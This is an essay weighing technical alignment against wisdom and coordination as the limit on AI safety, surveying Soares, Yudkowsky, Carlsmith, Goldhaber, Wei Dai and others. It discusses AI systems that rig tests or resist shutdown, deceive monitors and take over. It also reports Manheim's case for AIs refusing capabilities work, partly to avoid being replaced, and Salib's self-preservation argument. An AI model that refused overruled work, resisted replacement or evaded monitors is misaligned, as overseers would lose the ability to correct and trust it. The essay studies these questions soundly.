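# Unsolved technical alignment as the binding constraint on AI safety

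## The dispute and the terms it uses

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that would outdo people at almost every kind of intellectual work. None of them has a reliable way to make such a system do what its makers intend, and researchers call the search for one technical alignment. People who worry about this disagree over what humanity most lacks. Some think it is wisdom, meaning the ability to see the danger, weigh it and agree on a response. Others think wisdom can do little while the technical problem is unsolved. The disagreement matters because money and skilled people for AI safety are scarce, and the two camps would use them differently.

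Suppose the leaders of an AI laboratory must decide whether to let their best system design its successor, and that successor the next one, with people doing less of the work each time. This process is called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Nobody at the laboratory knows how to align the system it would eventually produce. This assumption is realistic. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had admitted in a blog post that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI". Suppose also that an excellent adviser, human or machine, correctly tells the leaders that there is a one-in-five chance the process ends in a system with aims its makers never wanted, that the laboratory's tests would probably miss this, and that the nearest competitor is eight months behind.

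The advice matters only through what the leaders decide. The engineers have the same methods they had the day before, so if the leaders go ahead regardless, the chance of disaster is still one in five. The leaders might instead call off the project, settle for something weaker, spend part of the eight months on alignment research, or approach the competitor and the government about a joint halt. Some of those decisions could eventually improve the methods, but none would do so by the next morning.

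### Wisdom first, and two answers

The case for wisdom starts from the idea that AI itself could supply much of it. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends building three groups of applications early. Some, such as forecasting tools and fact-checkers, would help people see what is coming. Others would help rivals reach agreements and verify that everyone keeps them, including agreements to develop AI slowly enough to be confident that it is safe. The rest would address particular dangers directly. Forethought argues that small gains in timing could matter a lot if a protective capability arrives just before the dangerous one it guards against instead of just after. A group can also speed up a useful tool on its own, whereas delaying a harmful one more often takes consensus. Forethought suggests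 that perhaps 30% of the people who work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) should focus on this now.

Leong proposes a bolder version in *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, a prize-winning competition essay. Many people expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI faster and faster. Leong thinks this would favour the reckless, because capabilities spread through open-source releases, publication and espionage, and because racing ahead brings resources while careful actors need time to work out what to do. Leong would rather set off a "wisdom explosion", in which people and AI advisers, perhaps spread over several cooperating organisations, become wiser together, and each gain makes it easier to tell good advice from bad. Leong argues that reckless actors would be less likely to want such a technology and worse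 at building it, and that if they acquired it, they might see their own foolishness. Leong presents this as an outline and concedes that the central term is vague and that intelligence is easier to train than wisdom, since developers can train it on problems with known solutions.

Neither essay dismisses technical work. Forethought's third group of applications includes automated alignment research, meaning research done mostly by AI systems. Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, based on a 2025 talk by the chief executive of a company that makes AI research tools, goes further. It lists better forecasting, agreement on what is true, well-advised decisions, trusted agreements and good oversight, but not methods for aligning AI, and calls the items on its list "more or less the whole problem".

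The rejoinder is that better judgment does not make AI safe while technical alignment is unsolved, because a well-advised developer who builds an unaligned superintelligence ends up with the same system as a badly advised one. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares makes the milder claim that success requires clearing technical, sociopolitical and moral hurdles, which would make good judgment necessary but not sufficient.

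The counter-reply is that actors with good judgment would delay powerful AI until someone had solved alignment. Goldhaber, in *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), expects trustworthy AI advisers to warn them to wait, and Wei Dai, in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026), proposes making AI systems good enough at strategy to help bring about a pause. OpenAI already accepts the principle. Its policy proposals for RSI rule out full autonomy "unless and until it can be done safely", which amounts to a promise to wait.

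### What the terms mean

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, even when nobody is checking. An AI coding system that writes honest code under supervision but rigs the tests when unsupervised is not aligned, however good its record looks. The definition doesn't require the intentions to be good, so a system that faithfully serves a tyrant counts as aligned. Many writers also include human values in the definition, as Fortune does, but leaving them out makes it easier to see which failures are technical.

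Technical alignment covers only the research and engineering methods for achieving this. It excludes laws, agreements and decisions about whether to build a system. A treaty that stops a dangerous project, for example, may prevent a catastrophe without aligning any AI system.

Judgment, or wisdom, is harder to define. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) treat human wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that calculation cannot settle, for example because the values at stake have no common scale or because nobody can list the possible outcomes. Some strategies, such as the rule of thumb "avoid the worst case", deal with the problem itself. Others help people choose among strategies. The paper gives the example of a leading cardiologist who consults a junior colleague on realising that the colleague knows the patient's history better. Deciding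 whether to build a machine smarter than its makers is such a problem in several ways.

In the dispute about AI, "judgment" needs a broader meaning, which is the ability of people and institutions, with or without AI advice, to see risks, weigh them and act on them together. One commenter on Wei Dai's post observes that plenty of people already realise that building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but cannot coordinate the world. If judgment meant only seeing the danger, this would weaken the counter-reply, because that awareness has not produced a halt. If judgment includes the power to act jointly, the counter-reply is close to true by definition, and the open question is whether anyone can supply that much judgment in time.

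Wei Dai uses a narrower term, "strategic competence", for skill at high-level planning under uncertainty, such as deciding whether and when to build a more powerful system. Wei Dai contrasts it with competence at philosophy. Training an AI in either depends on human evaluation because real-world feedback on both is scarce, but strategy has a clearer target and grows out of simpler planning skills that are easier to train. A strategically competent planner can still have bad aims, so Wei Dai warns that the proposal could backfire if the AI systems are not already aligned.

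Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds that it need not be as powerful as physics allows (*What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, 2025).

### What would count as a solution

People who share all these definitions can still misunderstand one another, because "solving alignment" can refer to targets of very different difficulty. The easiest is a single system that reliably does what its users want in the jobs they give it. A harder target is an AI researcher of roughly human ability that people can trust to work on aligning stronger systems. Aligning superintelligence is harder still. For that target, Carlsmith counts as failure any "loss of control", in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and become the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. Carlsmith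 also distinguishes several ways of avoiding failure, along with some stricter standards.

| Outcome or standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Avoiding the problem | Nobody builds superintelligent agents, and nobody loses control |
| Handling the problem | People build such agents and keep control, but can safely use them only for some tasks, such as mathematics, or under heavy restrictions |
| Solving the problem | People build such agents, keep control, and can safely draw on their main benefits |
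| Safety at all scales | People can go on safely to the most powerful AI that is possible at all |
| Fully competitive safety | Careful developers can do this and still keep pace with extremely reckless ones |
| Permanent safety | Control never fails afterwards |
| Complete alignment | The systems' motives are close to perfect |

Carlsmith aims at "solving" and sets the stricter standards aside, arguing that a safe superintelligence could help people meet them later if they need to. One of those standards, fully competitive safety, would require the safety tax (the extra burden of building a system safely) to fall almost to zero.

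"Avoiding" the problem counts as not failing and requires no technical breakthrough, which is enough to support the counter-reply. Humanity is avoiding the problem today, but Carlsmith doubts that this will last much longer. "Solving" the problem does not guarantee survival, because one developer might succeed too late, when a reckless competitor's system is already loose.

The two camps also tend to be concerned with different systems. Advocates of AI advisers need systems of roughly human ability that give honest advice, which is a real but comparatively modest alignment problem. The rejoinder concerns superintelligence, which is harder to align. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) warns against deploying superintelligent systems that nobody can "robustly align and control", and adds that learning to do so will take more technical work. One can consistently think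 that aligned advisers are within reach and that aligned superintelligence is not.

### One missing nutrient

A binding constraint is the one factor whose shortage limits the result, so that more of anything else changes nothing. If a field has enough nitrogen for eight tonnes of wheat per hectare but enough phosphorus for only three, it yields three. Doubling the nitrogen doesn't change that, while adding phosphorus raises the harvest until it reaches eight tonnes, when nitrogen becomes the limit. The rejoinder is that technical alignment limits AI safety as phosphorus limits this harvest, and that better judgment, like extra nitrogen, won't help until alignment improves.

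The comparison holds only if neither input can replace the other and the farmer is certain to plant. A farmer who has tested the soil can leave the field empty for a year. The field then yields no wheat, but the farmer wastes no seed and has time to find phosphorus.

People who make the rejoinder do not always mean the same thing by it, and the differences decide what evidence would count against them.

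- The strict form is that better judgment does nothing: while alignment is unsolved, any improvement leaves the risk where it was. Only this form treats alignment as a binding constraint in the exact sense. A single realistic case in which well-advised leaders put off a dangerous project, and used the delay well, is enough to refute it.
- The marginal form is that better judgment does little, perhaps because competitors carry on or because the delays are too short. This is a claim about size, and examples alone cannot settle it.
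- The priority form is that effort is better spent on alignment. Here the size of one effect is not enough, since the claim compares what the next researcher or the next million dollars would achieve in each field.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40%, and that a given sum would reduce it to 38% if spent on better advice or to 35% if spent on alignment research. The strict form is then false, the marginal form is arguable, and the priority form is true. If alignment proves so hard that spending the sum on it lowers the risk by only half a percentage point, the priority form is false, even though the value of advice has not changed. Forethought in effect rejects the priority form when it suggests that its tools will often do more good than direct technical work. At the opposite extreme, some people want the safety community to give up nearly all technical work and campaign for restraint.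 Carlsmith argues against them in a 2026 essay on holding back AI development.

### Safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint

*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) provides the most useful vocabulary for the dispute. On a single scale of AI power, a developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built so far, and its safety range extends up to the most powerful system it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range, which depends on three factors. Safety progress extends the range. Risk evaluation measures where the range ends and where the next system would fall. Capability restraint holds the frontier back when the next system would fall outside the range.

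Carlsmith compares the situation to an expedition in a dark cave whose walls carry patches of toxic slime that release poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat-lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress) and a weak flashlight that helps them spot it (risk evaluation), and they can always stand still until the way is clear (capability restraint). A better flashlight would give them a reason to stop when they see slime, although the rejoinder is correct that it would not melt any.

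Technical alignment is only part of safety progress, which for Carlsmith also includes measures that limit what a badly behaved system could do, such as restrictions on its environment and stronger defences in the wider world. Judgment plays its most visible role in the other two factors. The picture is deliberately simplified, since capability has many dimensions and risk rises gradually instead of starting at a fixed threshold. It is also much less reassuring when there are several developers, because each has its own frontier and its own range, and one developer's caution does not bind the rest.

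How much each factor matters depends on how hard alignment turns out to be, which nobody knows or can choose. Carlsmith therefore calculates the overall chance of failure by multiplying the probability of each level of difficulty by the chance that civilisation fails at that level, then adding the results. If alignment is easy, modest technical work may be enough, with little need for restraint. If it is very hard, safety depends mostly on restraint, and Carlsmith describes a strategy without it as a plan "to die".

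Carlsmith counts wisdom as part of backdrop capacity, his term for the general health of a civilisation, along with education, sound institutions and the ability to settle conflicts. Backdrop capacity contributes to all three factors, including safety progress. The comparison with nitrogen and phosphorus is therefore partly misleading, because a society with better judgment might also do better alignment research.

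## The case that good judgment cannot replace a missing method

People who make the rejoinder can accept that a wiser society might do better alignment research. Their complaint is that wisdom is not itself the research. At its strongest, the rejoinder has five premises:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence is safe only if it is aligned.
3. Nobody has a reliable method for aligning one.
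4. Good intentions and good advice do not supply a method.
5. The first serious failure may be the last, so nobody can count on learning the method from mistakes.

The conclusion that better judgment will not make AI safe follows only if the first premise means that somebody will build the system before a method exists, however wise everyone else becomes. That claim is much stronger than it looks, and most of the argument's problems come from it.

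Still, there are serious reasons for each premise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, defend the first in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to Kraus's (2025) review for Lawfare, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, they argue that some AI companies openly plan to build superintelligence and would profit from it, that AI could automate much of the research, and that no law of physics rules it out. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* adds that the companies keep racing even though leading industry figures have expressed concern about extinction.

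Yudkowsky illustrates the fourth premise in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. He writes that we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, because it would contain the simple ideas that work in practice. A wise adviser can tell a laboratory that it needs such a textbook, but the laboratory still won't have one.

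The fifth premise is that developers cannot rely on trial and error, which is how engineers usually get difficult things to work. Yudkowsky allows that people could solve alignment in a hundred years if they could start again after every fatal mistake. But they must succeed on what he calls the "first critical try", the first time they run a system able to kill everyone. Developers can learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand, but perhaps not how a system will act once it has that power. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) compares testing weaker systems to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to find out whether they would abuse real power.

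### Why alignment might fail as ability grows

The third premise needs more support than the lack of a method so far, because engineers often solve problems as they meet them and today's AI systems are mostly well behaved. Soares argues that this good behaviour might not last because capabilities generalise further than alignment. An AI system generalises when it copes with situations unlike those in its training. Soares expects that at some point a system will do this well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, but that the good behaviour its makers trained into it will not carry over. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

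The model for this is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever led our ancestors to leave more copies of their genes, and it worked through hunger and sexual desire because those ancestors could not reason about genes. Their descendants can, but they did not start eating and having sex for the sake of reproduction, and they invented condoms. They also reached the Moon, although natural selection had never favoured skill at building rockets. In a new environment, humans kept their abilities but mostly lost the link between their desires and reproduction.

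Soares thinks that AI training has the same imbalance. Accurate thinking helps with almost every task, so very different kinds of training push a system towards the same skills. *AGI Ruin* argues that training corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but that nothing corrects a wrong goal that produces the right behaviour in every training case. A system that has learned to be helpful under supervision might be pursuing helpfulness, approval or a high score, and its record would look the same. Greater ability can also weaken the restraints that developers add. They may train a system to let people shut it down, but a good enough planner will work out that it can achieve almost any goal better if it keeps running.

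Soares imagines a team called OpenMind that decides alignment was easy because its system follows instructions in video games, lets certain characters remove it from play and answers moral questions correctly. He thinks these results are weak evidence of how the system will behave after the turn. He admits this is awkward, since sceptics may get no further warning until it is too late. He names things that could change his mind, such as a better technical understanding of intelligence, or systems passing certain thresholds of ability without a turn, though he cannot say in advance which thresholds. If good behaviour before the turn is poor evidence against the theory, it does not support the theory either, so the case has to rest on the analogy and the reasoning about correction.

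The analogy is open to dispute. Kraus points out that no engineer oversaw evolution, paused it to check progress, or introduced clever tests. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, argues that people do care about something like genetic fitness, and that AI systems already follow instructions well outside the narrow areas where developers trained them to. A 2025 review of the exchange, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, helps explain why the two sides don't answer each other's arguments. Optimists argue that a robust motive to be obedient or helpful would guide an AI through many kinds of situations, while pessimists doubt that the AI has such a motive at all. The review is mostly pessimistic, and it attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy the AI has and how closely people supervise it.

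This affects the third premise. Methods that keep a closely supervised system behaving as intended may well exist already, but nobody has a method that would reliably work on a system that acts alone and in ways its supervisors cannot understand. Experiments on current models provide much more direct evidence about the first kind of system than about the second.

### Plans that miss the hard part

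In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares applies the same idea to about a dozen proposals. Most of the essay consists of imaginary conversations with their supporters, and he warns that he has probably misrepresented some of them. For each proposal, he asks what would keep the system aligned after the turn, and he usually concludes that the plan assumes the difficulty away.

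One proposal would train a second system to report what the first has learned, so that developers could catch the first starting to reason about deception. Soares replies that the first system might develop concepts that the second could not decode, and that a second system able to keep up would be powerful enough to need aligning too. Another proposal, which he associates with the researcher Eric Drexler, would divide the work among narrow AI services with no aims of their own. Soares expects that either the services would be too weak to matter or one of them would pose the whole alignment problem. He is more supportive of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, but expects it mainly to assist some other plan that does not yet exist.

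Soares also doubts that political proposals would solve the problem. He supports trying to get the leading laboratories to agree not to race, and grants that an alliance would take off some of the time pressure. But the alliance would still need leaders who could tell good plans from bad ones, and it would have to act before outsiders ended the world. He argues that global regulation cannot be done, that bureaucrats would not recognise a real solution, and that building an unaligned AGI gets cheaper every year. These are doubts about how much judgment the world can muster, and they don't show that more judgment would be useless. In the same passage, Soares calls good enough global coordination "a win condition".

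He says it is "flatly false" that he considers alignment close to impossible, and that the problem is about as hard as mastering other scientific fields has been. He worries that hardly anyone is working on the central difficulty. In 2022 he forecast "death by problem not assailed", which is partly a complaint about judgment, since researchers choose what to study and funders choose whom to pay.

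### Trusting an AI's advice

The conversation most relevant to AI advisers is about "truthful AI", a proposal Soares attributes to the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. If developers could train AI to be truthful in general, they could ask a system whether it was plotting to deceive them and, if so, how to fix it. Soares asks how they would make it truthful and keep it truthful after the turn.

He compares this with a simpler task, building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is easy to define as carbon atoms in a particular arrangement, but nobody knows how to make a highly capable AI pursue even that goal. Truthfulness is harder to define because it depends on what the listener comes to believe, which omissions are honest, and when translating the machine's unfamiliar concepts into human ones amounts to manipulation. Anyone who could make a highly capable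 AI reliably truthful would therefore already have the missing method for directing such a system at a goal of their choosing.

Yudkowsky and Soares add a recent example in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book. Elon Musk wanted his company xAI to build a "truth-seeking" AI. The company instructed its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated, and Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. The episode shows how loosely an instruction can control a current model, but it is weaker evidence of what a more careful company could achieve. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that building a truth-seeking AI would not make people safe, because a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would have little use for healthy, free humans.

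The circularity applies to AI advisers too. If a laboratory asks an AI as capable as its next system whether that system is safe to build, the laboratory needs to know that the adviser is aligned before it can rely on the answer, and it cannot learn this by asking the adviser. Using AI to do alignment research has the same problem. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with the researcher Ajeya Cotra, remarks that every major AI company plans to do this and that the plan sounds circular.

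Checking an AI's work may not make up for the lack of an alignment method. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that humans can't tell which proposed solutions to alignment are right. If developers find a flaw in an AI's plan, they can keep asking for new plans until they get one too complicated for them to find anything wrong with. That plan could still be flawed.

The best answer is that an adviser does not have to be a superintelligence. Kraus finds it hard to rule out that near-future systems will be capable enough to produce useful insights and aligned enough not to kill anyone. The researcher Richard Ngo gave a related reason for optimism in a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky. He said that at a certain point AI systems will be doing most of the work, so people may never face the hardest version of the problem alone.

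Weak advisers are also easier to check. If users get advice to delay from one, they can follow the reasoning, put the same question to models from other companies, and consult human experts. They can also check its forecasts against what happens. And they can trust its warnings more readily than its reassurances, because a mistaken warning usually means a delay of some months, while a mistaken reassurance could be catastrophic. This rule fails when waiting would let someone more reckless take the lead, and it doesn't help if the adviser's answers just match what its users hope to hear. But these are ordinary problems with advice, and people can work on them now.

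The circularity objection therefore applies to asking a superintelligence whether it is safe, but it is much weaker against a modest adviser whose errors people can survive. Yudkowsky's second argument is that a modest adviser cannot achieve enough. *AGI Ruin* holds that survival requires a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building unaligned AGI, and that any AI capable of this is too powerful to be safe without alignment. One inadequate measure he describes is using GPT-4 to improve public debate on Twitter with scientifically literate arguments. He thought this would be "cool" but would not stop a careless laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

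That is a fair reply to anyone who expects better public debate to be enough by itself. But it assumes that the AI must be the one to stop AI projects. Governments could stop them with technology they already have, and advisers might give them a reason to want to.

### MIRI's case and the objections to it

*The Problem* combines many of these points into one argument. It argues that AI will not stall at human level, because machines already exceed brains in speed and memory and developers can enlarge them at will. Superintelligent systems will behave as though they had goals, because solving long and complicated problems requires persisting through obstacles. Developers will not be able to choose those goals. MIRI considers getting any chosen goal into a system a more fundamental problem than picking the right one, because current training shapes the system's behavior but gives no way to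 verify its goals. A system with the wrong goals would compete with people for control and resources, and it would win. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

The book's central claim is that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques". Yudkowsky and Soares liken alignment to three kinds of engineering that leave little room for error. Faults in a space probe may appear only after launch, when nobody can reach it. A nuclear reaction can escalate faster than its operators can respond. Computer security has to withstand an intelligent opponent who looks for the one case the designers missed, and with superintelligence that opponent may be the system itself.

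Kraus considers the case vivid but unproven because it depends on three open questions. One is how hard alignment is, which concerns the third premise. Comparisons with reactors and probes are informative, but other comparisons are possible. Nuclear weapons, for example, were developed from lethal explosives, while the predecessors of superintelligence have so far been comparatively harmless chat assistants. This undermines near-certainty, but it gives no reason to think that a reliable method is close.

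The second premise concerns whether a misaligned system would succeed in taking over. Kraus suggests that better security could make it harder for a system to steal a copy of itself, that cheap language models could monitor more powerful ones for signs of malice, and that other AI agents might oppose a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on the human side either. Monitoring seems strongest for moderately superhuman systems. Against a mature superintelligence, it would depend on the weaker models understanding what the stronger one was doing.

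In the book's story, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet the company behind it does no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. Kraus finds this implausible and argues that job losses, deepfake scams and other visible disruptions could alarm the public and lead governments to act before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares expect little from such alarm because they think humanity is not good at responding to shocks. Kraus replies that assessing such a sweeping claim would take a book of its own.

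Kraus also challenges the fifth premise. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a clean break between AI that is weak enough to study safely and AI that is strong enough to kill everyone. If progress is more gradual, each generation of systems could help make the next one safe, and methods that worked on one would probably need only small changes for its successor. This is a good reason to doubt that a single leap will make every safety method fail at once. Gradual progress would still lead to a first critical try, when a system really could take over, but developers might reach it with experience of systems only slightly weaker.

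### What the pessimists recommend

MIRI, like others who are most convinced that alignment is unsolved, still sees a use for good judgment. It holds that judgment cannot make an unaligned superintelligence safe but might prevent anyone from building one. It wants an effective worldwide ban to halt progress towards superintelligence until people can align it, and thinks the delay might have to last for several generations of researchers. The book likewise calls for an international treaty. Such a halt would require governments to see a danger, weigh it and act on it together, which is what judgment means in this dispute. MIRI therefore rejects the strict form of the rejoinder, that better judgment can do nothing while alignment is unsolved.

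Yudkowsky also blames the failure he expects partly on human folly. In April 2022, as Kraus recounts, he wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment "or even try very hard". *AGI Ruin* contrasts our world with imaginary worlds that survive, where half the people who went into string theory work on alignment instead and key people look for flaws in their own plans. The supplement draws a comparison with password rules. In 2017 the person who wrote official guidelines demanding gibberish passwords apologised for them, but in 2025 banks still required such passwords, although longer, more memorable ones are safer. The banks had access to experts but did not know which ones to believe. In an interview with Daniel Faggella, Yudkowsky even discussed augmenting human beings as a safer path to AGI.

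### Four ways for judgment to matter

The strict form of the argument is false if good judgment can reduce the risk in even one way. It might do so in at least four ways: by helping people choose better research, gain time, recognise that a system is not ready, or decide not to build it. Each of these challenges a different premise, and all are compatible with the claim that a superintelligence is safe only if it is aligned.

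One objection to the fourth premise is that good advice can direct people to research that is more likely to find a method, even though the advice does not contain one. Soares estimated in 2022 that the lines of work he found most relevant would need about a century at their existing pace. He also wrote that a hundred largely independent research programmes of the right kind, with two hundred people working on them, might put the odds in humanity's favour even if he expected each one to fail. A funder who took this seriously could start assembling such programmes without knowing which would succeed.

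The difficulty is that the funder has to recognise the right kind of work. *AGI Ruin* claims that the field cannot recognise real progress, so another billion dollars would mostly buy noise. MIRI similarly doubts that a well-funded crash programme would identify solutions that won't kill us, and calls this "an organizational and bureaucratic problem, and not just a technical one". If they are right, money alone will not help much, and the ability to recognise good work becomes more valuable.

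The third premise is that nobody has a reliable method now. Gaining time could change that, since somebody may have one in twenty years. Yudkowsky was scornful of short delays in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a chat with invited participants in September 2021. When one of them asked about stirring up public fear of AI research, he wondered what three months or two years of delay would be for "if we all die at the end". That is a good objection to a delay that nobody uses or that is too short to use, but it is much weaker against the delay of several generations that MIRI now has in mind.

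Recognising that a system is not ready weakens the fifth premise, because a failure can be the last one only if somebody runs the system. A laboratory that correctly reads the warning signs can stop before the critical try and keep its chance to learn. Yudkowsky replies that knowing a medium-strength system is planning to kill us does not enable anyone to build a stronger one that isn't. If one company refuses to run its system, another may run something similar two years later. The first company has then delayed the danger, which has some value, but has not removed it. How much stopping achieves depends on how many others are close behind and whether the warning persuades them to stop too.

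Deciding not to build superintelligence counters the first premise, and it would be the most complete answer if everyone did it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that somebody builds superintelligence before a method exists, and a 90% chance of catastrophe if they do. The risk from this source is then 81%. If better judgment lowers the first probability to 80%, the risk falls to 72% without any progress on alignment. The strict form holds only if the first probability stays the same no matter what anyone understands or agrees to.

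Yudkowsky came close to making this case in the 2021 discussion. A participant asked whether technical or social difficulties explained his grim outlook, and he answered that technical ones did. He said that even if the social situation were vastly improved, everybody would still die, because a handful of cooperating projects could not prevent somebody else from building AGI three months or two years later. The participant objected that this sounded like a very large coordination problem, since humanity as a whole could not agree to refrain. Yudkowsky replied that he had not been considering a humanity with a telepathic hive mind. He had written fiction about a world that managed to shut down its computing industry, but he did not believe Earth would ever do so. He concluded that "relative to remotely plausible levels of future coordination, we have a technical problem."

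The participant was right about the logic. Yudkowsky conceded in his answer that enough coordination would prevent the catastrophe, but estimated that people will never achieve it. This marginal form of the rejoinder is a claim about how much judgment the world can realistically acquire, so evidence about politics and institutions bears on it as much as evidence about AI does. Yudkowsky also acknowledged, in the preface to the same discussion, that such pessimism can be self-fulfilling, since people who think coordination is impossible will not attempt it.

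## The reply that wise actors would wait

Supporters of the counter-reply start from Yudkowsky's concession that enough coordination would prevent the catastrophe. They agree that wisdom cannot align a superintelligence, but they think a wise civilisation would not build one given current knowledge. Some hope that AI could help people become wise enough in time.

### Advisers with sound and shared methods

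Goldhaber gives the most explicit version of this argument in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*. Goldhaber assumes that people turn to AI systems as trusted advisers, and that the advisers deserve this trust because they have "good epistemics", which means roughly that they consistently use reliable methods to find out what is true and avoid deceiving themselves. Goldhaber also assumes that they have "shared epistemics", enough common ground for different advisers and their users to trust one another's reasoning. If these assumptions hold, Goldhaber concludes that the advisers would tell people to avoid an intelligence explosion if and only if it really is dangerous, and that humanity could coordinate around that advice.

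The words "if and only if" matter to Goldhaber. Good advisers might conclude that the danger is exaggerated, and he strongly rejects building advisers to promote a pause. If a developer settles the answer in advance, people who disagree have no reason to believe it. He is proposing a way to find out whether to wait, and he expects that the answer may well be yes.

Shared methods are the most demanding of the assumptions. An American and a Chinese adviser might both put the risk of disaster at 50%. But if neither government can follow how the other's adviser reached that figure, each may suspect a trick, because a government that wanted to overtake its rival would also say the technology was too dangerous to build. Goldhaber notes that good methods might produce agreement by themselves. Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's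 conclusions cannot go on disagreeing. Real advisers won't be perfectly rational, so Goldhaber makes shared methods a separate requirement.

He describes two ways in which this could lead to a halt. In one, everyone has an adviser. Developers have largely eliminated sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and the advisers look after each user's considered interests as a good trustee would. Many users, perhaps all, would lose from an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, and their advisers point this out. The advisers also work out that almost everyone else is hearing much the same thing. Goldhaber expects a "preference cascade", in which people discover how widely others share their view and become more willing to act on it. He thinks a supermajority with this shared knowledge would stop the race.

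In the other scenario, governments receive the advice. Each government has a motive to sabotage its rivals' AI projects before any of them gains a decisive lead, a standoff Goldhaber compares to nuclear deterrence. Advisers make sure leaders understand the situation and the likely results of their moves, which lowers the risk of a catastrophic mistake. They also recommend hardware and institutions that would let each side check on the others.

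Both stories have gaps. Goldhaber does not explain how a change in public opinion would influence the people who decide what a laboratory trains next. Governments can stop a project, but they have the strongest motives to distrust advice that suits a rival.

Goldhaber has six doubts of his own. Advisers may simply make each user's existing beliefs sound more convincing. His argument assumes that people can check whether the advice is wise, which may be too hard. The advisers may be biased, especially about AI, because many of the companies that build these systems would profit from playing down catastrophic risk. Many groups will say their AI is truthful, and people may not be able to tell which ones to believe. Relying on advisers could gradually lead humans to stop making the decisions. And trustworthy advisers may take much longer to build than merely clever ones.

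Wei Dai raised a similar doubt in a comment on Goldhaber's follow-up, *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*. Current AI needs far more data than a human does to learn the same thing. It therefore gets very good at games, mathematics and programming, where data or feedback is plentiful, and lags in philosophy and long-range strategy. Teaching AI to learn from less data would improve its judgment but might also make it more capable at everything else. Goldhaber agreed that this pattern is an obstacle. He suggested two ways around it, neither yet shown to work: collecting data on good reasoning about messy questions, for which he had no ready examples, or building larger systems around existing models to get better reasoning from them.

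### AI systems that would help people pause

In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, posted in February 2026, Wei Dai suggests that AI systems good enough at strategy may realise that recursive self-improvement is too dangerous, because they are not yet good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy to manage it. They could then persuade or help humans to arrange a global pause. For example, an AI asked to plan its successor's training might report that it could not check the successor's aims, then help its developers make that case to a regulator or draft terms to offer a rival laboratory. Wei Dai had previously hoped to make AI good enough at philosophy to guide people through the whole transition, but turned to strategy because that goal may be too hard.

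Wei Dai offers the plan to people who are fairly confident that near-human-level systems will be aligned but worry about what comes afterwards. The plan could backfire if those systems are not aligned. One commenter fears that a moderately misaligned system could have enough strategic skill to work out how to align its own successors.

In this plan the AI advises and humans decide. Manheim, in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, wants AI systems to refuse any work on future systems that does not put safety first. One of his reasons is that a model doing such work builds its replacement rather than improving itself, and the company then discards the old model. Wei Dai objects that AI systems may not be competent enough to choose refusal, just as many humans still choose to work on capabilities. Wei Dai also argues that an AI that refuses its developers' instructions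 is misaligned with their intentions, so they can probably train the refusal out of it. Manheim largely concedes this, writing that companies can try again until a model complies, and that AI systems may be no better than people at coordinating when local incentives reward dangerous behaviour.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes the possibility of wise AI seriously. *When AI builds itself*, which it published in June 2026, considers what might happen when AI can design its own successors. It suggests that if the models could not solve alignment, they might be "sufficiently wise to halt development". Anthropic mentions this alongside a much worse possibility, that small faults would compound from one generation to the next until people lost control, and says that it is least certain about this part of the future.

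AI systems might also have selfish reasons to wait. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a more capable AI threatens a less capable one for the same reasons it threatens humans. In one of his examples, an AI that makes paper clips builds a more powerful AI to collect steel, and the new system starts dismantling the hardware its maker runs on. Copying the original goal into the new system may not help, because if each system gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, the two become rivals for the same resources.

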